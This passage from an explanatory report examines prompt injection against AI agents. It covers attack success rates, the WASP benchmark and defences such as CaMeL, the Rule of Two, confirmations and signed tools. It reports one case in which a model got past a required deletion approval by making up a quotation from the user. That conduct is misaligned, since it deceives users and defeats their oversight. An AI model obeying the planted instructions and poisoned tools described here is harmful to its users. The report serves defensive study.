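| Coding, older version of Shade | 200 | 9.26% (31 of 40) | 2.05% (18 of 40) |
| Coding, stronger version of Shade | 200 | 56.87% (38 of 40) | 12.80% (36 of 40) |
| Computer use, Shade | 200 | 0.07% (2 of 14) | 0.07% (2 of 14) |
| Browser, attacks by professional testers | 10 | 2.64% (10 of 110) | 0% (0 of 110) |

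Attacks on the same model therefore succeed between zero and 57% of the time, depending on the task, the attacker and the safeguards. The probes helped a great deal in coding but not at all in computer use, where few attacks succeeded even without them.

The coding figures include responses from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, because a separate classifier sends it requests that look like hacking. In the test with the stronger attacker, Opus 4.8 handled about 64% of the requests and accounted for every successful attack. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to one. This result may overstate Fable's resistance, because the classifier could have diverted the most dangerous instructions. But it makes no difference to a user which model followed the attacker's instructions, and a safeguard against hacking seems to have made the product easier to hijack. Anthropic says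 it is working on how its classifiers interact.

Fable 5.2 replaced Fable 5.1 in November. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that it blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests. If fewer requests now go to an older model, the coding results may have changed considerably.

The zero for browsers is encouraging, but the testers developed their attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 and then reused them, so nobody had tuned them to Fable 5.1 or its safeguards. Even if the 110 scenarios were a random sample of real situations, a result of zero would be consistent with attacks succeeding in up to about 2.7% of those situations. Opus 5 had also scored zero, on an earlier set of 129 browser scenarios, which prompted The Decoder to suggest that the problem might be solved. On the later set, with safeguards off, attacks succeeded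 against Opus 5 in 7 of 110 scenarios.

OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Outside researchers' results for its models vary as widely as those for Claude. GPT-5.5 resisted most of Shaikh and Montaruli's poisoned tool descriptions, while MemGhost's emails fooled GPT-5.4 in most background runs. The tests differ too much to say which model is safer.

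Companies tend to use cheap models to read pages in bulk, but small models were the easiest to fool in the crawl study. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's best models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. It did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark, mostly when operating a computer through its screen.

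### Where the 86% comes from

Google DeepMind's *AI Agent Traps* says that simple planted instructions partly take over agents in up to 86% of scenarios, and articles about the paper often repeat this figure. It appears to come from WASP, a 2025 benchmark by Evtimov and colleagues. They put instructions on copies of GitLab and Reddit, in places where any user can write, and gave web agents ordinary tasks there.

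In tests on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agents began to follow the planted instruction in 16% to 86% of cases, depending on the model and the set-up. They completed the attacker's goal in only 0% to 17% of cases, often because they were not capable enough to carry out the steps.

The high rate from early 2025, when a person could write the attack by hand, doesn't describe how current leading models respond to simple planted text. On Anthropic's browser test, attempts by professional testers succeeded 2.64% of the time against Fable 5.1 without safeguards. But current agents have largely lost the clumsiness that kept older ones from completing an attack, so an agent that starts to obey is now more likely to finish. The Fable 5.1 card happens to report a rate close to the early 2025 one: the stronger version of Shade succeeded in 86.87% of attempts against Fable 5, the previous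 model, in coding tasks without probes. Reaching that rate now takes a trained attacker and 200 tries per scenario.

### Separating the plan from the page

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published a design called CaMeL in 2025. They assumed that a model will sometimes obey planted text, so they designed the system to limit what obeying can achieve. CaMeL builds on Willison's idea of using two models and never showing the untrusted text to the one in charge.

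Suppose a user asks an agent to send the minutes of a meeting to the address in a shared document. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, describes the steps:

1. A planning model reads only the user's request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: open the document, extract the address, send the minutes there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
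3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the document and returns the address.
4. The interpreter stores the address with a tag that records where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before the minutes go out, a policy checks the call and the tags and either allows it or denies it.

If an attacker has planted an instruction in the document to delete the user's files, the second model may well follow it, but it can't delete anything or change the plan. The attacker could instead replace the address in the document. Keeping the models apart wouldn't prevent this, because the user did ask for the minutes to be sent. The tags can prevent it, because they let the policy block sending private minutes to an address from a document that strangers can edit.

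This design is the best answer to the argument that models can't reliably separate instructions from data because both arrive in a single stream. The models can still be confused, but ordinary code grants permission, so rewording the attack doesn't help. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), which compares the design with retraining, sandboxes and filters, adds that it works with models whose internals a company can't change.

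In the original tests, an agent using CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks on a standard benchmark, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without it. Someone also has to write the policies. If they are too strict, the agent keeps stopping to ask, and if they are too loose, the tags give no protection. *Operationalizing CaMeL* describes the choice of Python as a weakness, because the language's flexibility makes it hard to prove in advance where data can flow.

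CaMeL's design doesn't fit jobs in which untrusted content has to shape the plan, such as dealing with whatever is in a user's inbox. It is also vulnerable to poisoned tool descriptions, because the planning model has to read them to write its program. CaMeL protects that model from web pages but assumes that the tools are trustworthy, and with WebMCP the page supplies the tools.

### Limits on permissions

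David C recommends that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level, a rule that came out of a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista on X. An agent reading a stranger's email could then do only what the user would let that stranger do.

Meta's Rule of Two, from October 2025, is easier to apply. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties:

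- it processes text that an attacker could have written
- it can reach private data or sensitive systems
- it can change something or communicate with the outside

If a task needs all three, a person should supervise it, or there should be some other reliable check. The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta but is broader, since the third property also covers payments and deletions.

An instruction planted in a review could manipulate a shopping agent that has a saved card. The developer could split the work between two sessions, one that reads reviews but has no card and one that pays but never reads reviews. The first session must still pass its result to the second, and if it passes free text, that text may include a planted instruction. Passing only a product number from a fixed list would prevent this, although the first session could still choose the wrong product.

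An agent with two of the properties can still do harm. One that has no private data but can read the web and post messages could spread a scam. An agent that can only read may give its user false advice, and the user can then cause harm by acting on it. Correct permissions can also still allow data theft. *Operationalizing CaMeL* gives the example of a sandbox that lets an agent send email, where an attacker only needs to get the agent to write a plausible email.

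A strict reading of the rule makes agents less useful, because people buy them so that one program can read, decide and act, and the rule takes away one of the three. Developers can reduce this loss with narrower permissions, such as a spending limit or a list of approved recipients. The tolerable-risk reply is strongest here, because such a limit holds however clever the wording of an attack. A company can be fairly sure that an agent with a $20 limit won't spend $2,000, even if it can't be sure that the agent will refuse 99.9% of attacks next month.

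### Asking the user

A confirmation step lets a person stop a bad action. It works best for rare actions with clear details, such as a payment to an unfamiliar name. If an agent asks every minute, people start to approve without reading. *AI Agent Traps*, a paper by DeepMind researchers, predicts that attackers will exploit this with misleading, technical-sounding summaries, according to The Decoder.

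The dialog also has to show the details that matter, which Cursor's did not in Invariant Labs' test. The software also has to check that a person answered. Constantin describes how Claude for Chrome accepted a click that another browser extension had forged.

An agent can bypass its own confirmation step even without an attacker. While monitoring internal use of Fable 5.1, Anthropic found a case in which a deletion required the user's explicit approval, and the model made up a quotation from the user. Such workarounds occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. Because they can happen, the software should receive approval directly from the user rather than through the model.

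Anthropic has partly replaced confirmations with auto mode, now the default in its coding agent. Probes check incoming content, and a second classifier blocks tool calls that look dangerous, so an attack has to get past both. Auto mode spares users constant confirmation requests and produced the zero in the browser test. But the classifier might not block payment of a $3 licence fee, because it resembles an ordinary purchase.

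### Signed and reviewed tools

A digital signature on a tool shows who published it and that nobody has altered it since. Checking both the signature and a stored fingerprint of the approved description would stop a supplier from quietly changing a tool after approval, and would add little overhead.

A signature doesn't show that the publisher is honest, since a supplier can sign a poisoned description. Signing also fails if an attacker gets the publisher's credentials, as happened with Cline. A human reviewer can catch some of these attacks by comparing a tool's description with its code. But reviews take time, and PromptArmor's count of connectors suggests that suppliers revise their tools often. A marketplace has to either review every update, which slows down honest suppliers, or approve some without review.

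On the open web, WebMCP tools arrive with the page, so there is usually no chance to review them first. The browser can confirm which site they came from, which helps when the site is, for example, a bank's, but does little when the user has never heard of the site.

### Content that gives no orders

Most of these defences look for instructions or limit what instructions can achieve, but the sentence in the Reddit extract that recommended an invented restaurant contains no instructions. The table shows what each defence could do about that sentence.

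| Defence | Effect on the invented recommendation |
|---|---|
| Training to ignore planted instructions | None, since there is no instruction |
| Filters for planted instructions | None, unless they also remove honest advice |
| Removing hidden text | None if the sentence is visible |
| CaMeL | The plan runs correctly with a false name in it; a policy might block a payment |
| Permission limits | Cap the loss but leave the advice unchanged |
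| User confirmation | Helps if the user checks the restaurant |
| Signed and reviewed tools | None, since the search tool works as described |

Telling the model to be careful doesn't do much either, as the tests with misleading charts and the imitation shop found.

The useful defences here concern how an agent handles evidence. It can look for a second source that doesn't depend on the first, check an address against a map, and tell the user who made each claim. These checks take extra searches and time. They would probably have exposed the invented restaurant, but they work less well against the Chinese marketing network, whose thousands of accounts can supply several seemingly independent sources. Search engine penalties also remove some of these pages before an agent sees them.

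The DeepMind researchers also propose reputation systems for sources and a web standard for marking content meant for AI, according to The Decoder. Manipulators could leave out the marks that honest publishers would use. A reputation score for a whole site wouldn't have helped in the restaurant case, because people trust Reddit for its users' recommendations, and anyone can post one.

True but slanted content is even harder to defend against, because it passes a fact-check. If a seller tunes a description to one model, a developer could compare the choices of several models, or remove the description and let the agent compare only prices, measurements and ratings. Either would weaken the seller's influence, but without the description the agent would miss useful details found only there, such as that a phone cover is slippery.
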